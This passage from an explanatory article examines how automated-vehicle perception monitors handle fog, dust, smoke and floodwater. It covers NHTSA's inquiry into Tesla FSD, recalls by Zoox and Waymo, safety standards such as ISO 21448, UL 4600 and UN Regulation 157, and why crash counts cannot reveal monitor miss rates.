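On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said its cameras had a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If that is true, the monitor has one less condition to detect, but the capability wouldn't help the cameras see through dust. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated monitor or which cars had it.

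### The interval between fog and warning

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a 24-part request for information, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It concerns conditions that a car can't clear for itself. General rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them, but fog and airborne dust do. For every such condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, NHTSA asked for:

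- the time from when the obscuring condition comes into view until the system recognizes it
- the time from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- the time from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- the time from the alert until the system disengages
- any braking, slowing or steering at or before that point

These intervals matter separately because each has a different remedy. Suppose a car drives into dust and crashes 8 seconds later. The monitor takes 6 seconds to detect the dust and another second to alert the driver, which leaves the driver 1 second to react. Alerting the driver immediately after detection would leave 2 seconds. Detecting the dust in 2 seconds, with the same 1-second delay before the alert, would leave 5. If the car also began slowing as soon as dust seemed likely, the driver would have more time and any crash would be less harmful.

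An alert also has to get the driver's attention. According to NHTSA, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The agency wants to know why, and what tests Tesla did on drivers' ability to recognize the alert and respond. A driver who is looking elsewhere can easily miss a silent message, and NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits. The change could still be reasonable if the old alert sounded so often that drivers had learned to ignore it.

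Tesla's public statements may affect how closely drivers watch the road. NHTSA's letter quotes Musk replying "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla also states in a website footnote that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. NHTSA asked the company whether each of 15 such statements and videos is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

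The letter also covers false alarms. Tesla must describe every change since April 2023 meant to reduce needless braking or slowing in poor visibility, and say whether the change made the system miss more real hazards. Tesla had good reason to make such changes, because NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in 2022 after drivers complained that their cars lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing in front of them. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that complaints rose after Tesla dropped radar and later fell, from 45 incidents in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. NHTSA closed that investigation partly because of the decline, but complaint numbers also depend on publicity and had risen after a recall announcement in 2021.

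It is therefore unclear whether Tesla reduced false alarms by accepting more misses. To find out, NHTSA asked for the number of true alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences for two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked for the alarm thresholds, the reasons for any adjustments, and the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the training and test data. It requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

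Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond. Neither a public version of its answer nor a decision by NHTSA seems to have appeared. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the inquiry as open.

### Zoox and the smoke

On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not closed off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. In July Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because their software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", according to its NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox identified no injuries.

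That wording covers more than one failure. The account of the event doesn't separate them, and Zoox left the field for the cause blank. The car braked and steered, so it reacted to something. If it recognized the smoke too late, a faster monitor might have been enough. If it ignored the smoke and braked for a fire engine that appeared at close range, it needed a monitor that could recognize how little of the road the car could see. If it mistook the smoke for a solid object, its perception was wrong, although braking was the right thing to do.

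It is also unclear whether the cars could detect smoke before the software update of 15 July. Zoox described the update as an improvement to an "existing capability" for detecting and responding to heavy smoke, but Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* describes it as adding smoke detection. If Zoox's wording is accurate, the cars already had some means of detecting smoke, and it failed or reacted too late. That would be more useful for other engineers to know than that a feature was missing, but Zoox hasn't published how the capability worked.

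Before the update was ready, Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, according to an earlier version of the filing that NHTSA also published. Such a restriction can work even if the car doesn't recognize smoke, but someone has to know where the fire is, so it doesn't protect a car that arrives before the fire is reported.

In an earlier recall, Zoox warned that a stationary or very slow vehicle could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and start to move (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). A separate system, independent of the detector, detects impacts and alerts remote staff. It could alert them to the danger if a collision had put the person on the ground, but not if the person had fallen without touching the vehicle.

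### Waymo, floodwater and traffic cones

Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems over the flooding problem described at the start as a failure of decision rather than perception. On 20 April 2026, the day of the incident, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. Waymo's filing with NHTSA lists this as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development. Waymo had in effect narrowed the operational design domain so its cars would less often have to decide whether to cross water.

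The restriction did not prevent another incident. Claims Journal (2026) reported that on 20 May an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo said in a statement quoted by CBT News that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". The statement doesn't make clear whether the car stopped itself or the water stopped it, but if the car stopped itself, it did so too late to stay out of the flood.

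The Next Web reports that the flooding in Atlanta began before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood warning. A control that relies on official warnings can't work in that interval, so the car has to detect the water and stop. Waymo suspended service in several cities, including Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Suspending service avoids the danger, but it leaves riders without the robotaxis.

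The public record also leaves unclear whether perception contributed to the April decision. The car had detected water that was "potentially" too deep to cross, but Waymo has not published the car's depth estimate or how uncertain it was. If the estimate was good, the planning rules were wrong to let the car drive on. If it was far too low, perception contributed too. In either case, a monitor could have correctly reported "water ahead, depth unknown" and still not have helped, because nothing in the car turned that report into a stop.

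Waymo issued a recall because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes in construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the zone, but does not specify whether one or both causes applied. In April, cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so a site that causes an error in one car will probably cause the same error in others.

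The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made a car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. With this last change, an uncertain detection can slow the car without requiring a full stop. The remedy evidently did not solve the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 Waymo stopped driving on US freeways after California barred its cars from them, and filed another recall over closed lanes.

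A second recall that month followed a collision involving a Waymo car. The car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic, and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Details are scarce, but the case resembles that of the simulated deer that left the radar's field of view. A car needs to keep track of a hidden officer for as long as the officer's instructions may still apply.

### What standards and rules require

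None of these companies had to meet a numerical US standard for how well a monitor detects smoke, fog or water. NHTSA can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, so its investigators have to base their case on what went wrong. The agency aims to finish broader competency standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's current term ends, according to Transport Topics. Until then, companies can follow several voluntary standards.

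ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. It sets numerical targets for detecting faults. At its strictest level, at most 1% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware may come from faults that can cause the hazard on their own and that no safety mechanism covers. The standard also requires the system to detect a fault and react before the fault can cause harm.

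Those targets suit a memory chip, because engineers can estimate how often it fails and list how it can fail. They don't cover a working camera that faces the sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards like this, where a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. The standard requires engineers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk and test what remains. Each manufacturer chooses and justifies its own acceptance criteria, so two companies can follow the standard with very different miss rates for fog.

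ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends this work to AI components, including their training data and their performance after release. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also requires measurements that would reveal a false claim in that argument. For example, a company might claim that its monitor catches 95% of blocked lenses, a figure that UL 4600 does not prescribe. If inspections after each shift show that the monitor catches 80%, the company has to revise the argument or the monitor.

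UN regulations have legal force in the countries that apply them, which do not include the United States. Regulation 157 took effect in 2021 for cars that keep their lane without constant supervision, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130. The car must have ways to detect conditions that shorten its detection range and to compensate for them, for instance by slowing down or handing over to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a handover request, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to stop safely. Regulation 171, from 2024, covers driver-assistance systems that need continuous supervision, as FSD does. The UN forum that writes these rules planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in mid-2026.

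Regulation 157 also sets a minimum forward detection range, 46 metres for the original 60 km/h version. This requirement applies to the sensors and does not specify how often the car must notice that fog has cut the range to 30 metres. A duty to detect when the car leaves its operational design domain is weaker than a required detection rate. A manufacturer can show that it has a fog detector that worked in the approval tests. To set a rate, the regulation would also have to specify what counts as fog, what share of encounters the monitor must catch, how quickly, and with how many false alarms.

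For example, a rule might require an alert within 2 seconds in 95% of cases where visibility falls below 100 metres, with no more than one false alert per 100 hours. Showing this at 95% confidence would again take at least 59 independent encounters without a miss, plus about 300 hours of driving without a false alert. That much testing is feasible. Agreeing on the conditions is harder, because a monitor tuned to pass a test in artificial fog may do worse in smoke, and no list of tested conditions can be complete. These difficulties are a reasonable argument for leaving the choice to manufacturers, but the argument would be stronger if manufacturers had to publish the rates they chose and the rates they achieved.

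### What crashes cannot show

Investigators find some of a monitor's misses because they end in crashes, but its successes leave no such record. Suppose one fleet drives into blinding glare 10,000 times. Its monitor gives a timely warning 9,900 times, and nine of the 100 misses end in a crash. Another fleet drives into glare 100 times, its monitor never gives a timely warning, and nine of those drives end in a crash. Both fleets' reports show nine crashes without a timely warning, although the first monitor catches 99% of cases and the second catches none.

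The nine Tesla crashes therefore can't show how often the monitor fails, but they can show that it failed in ordinary conditions, which is enough to justify an investigation. Zoox reported that its review found only one event of this kind, but that doesn't give a failure rate either without the number of times its cars met heavy smoke. One failure would be a fairly good record if they had met it 50 times, but not if they had met it only once.

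Crash counts also understate the number of misses. If an attentive driver prevents a crash by braking in the fog before FSD reacts, regulators may never learn of the miss. Some crashes may also be missing from the count. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly.

Overall crash rates have a different limitation because they reflect the car and its driver together. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures as 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. The FSD figures cover only the roads where drivers chose to use it. If drivers switch FSD off in thick fog, or the monitor makes them take over, the most dangerous miles count as manual driving, so a good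 monitor could improve FSD's figures partly by handing those miles to the driver.

No operator of robotaxis, delivery robots or drones appears to publish how often its perception monitors catch real failures, how often they raise false alarms and how much warning they give. The counts that NHTSA has requested from Tesla would come closest, but their value depends on how Tesla chose and labelled the examples in the datasets it assembled. NHTSA also requested monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not the mileage in fog, glare or dust needed to calculate how often the monitor fails per encounter. The counts may never become public, because Tesla can ask the agency to withhold confidential business information.
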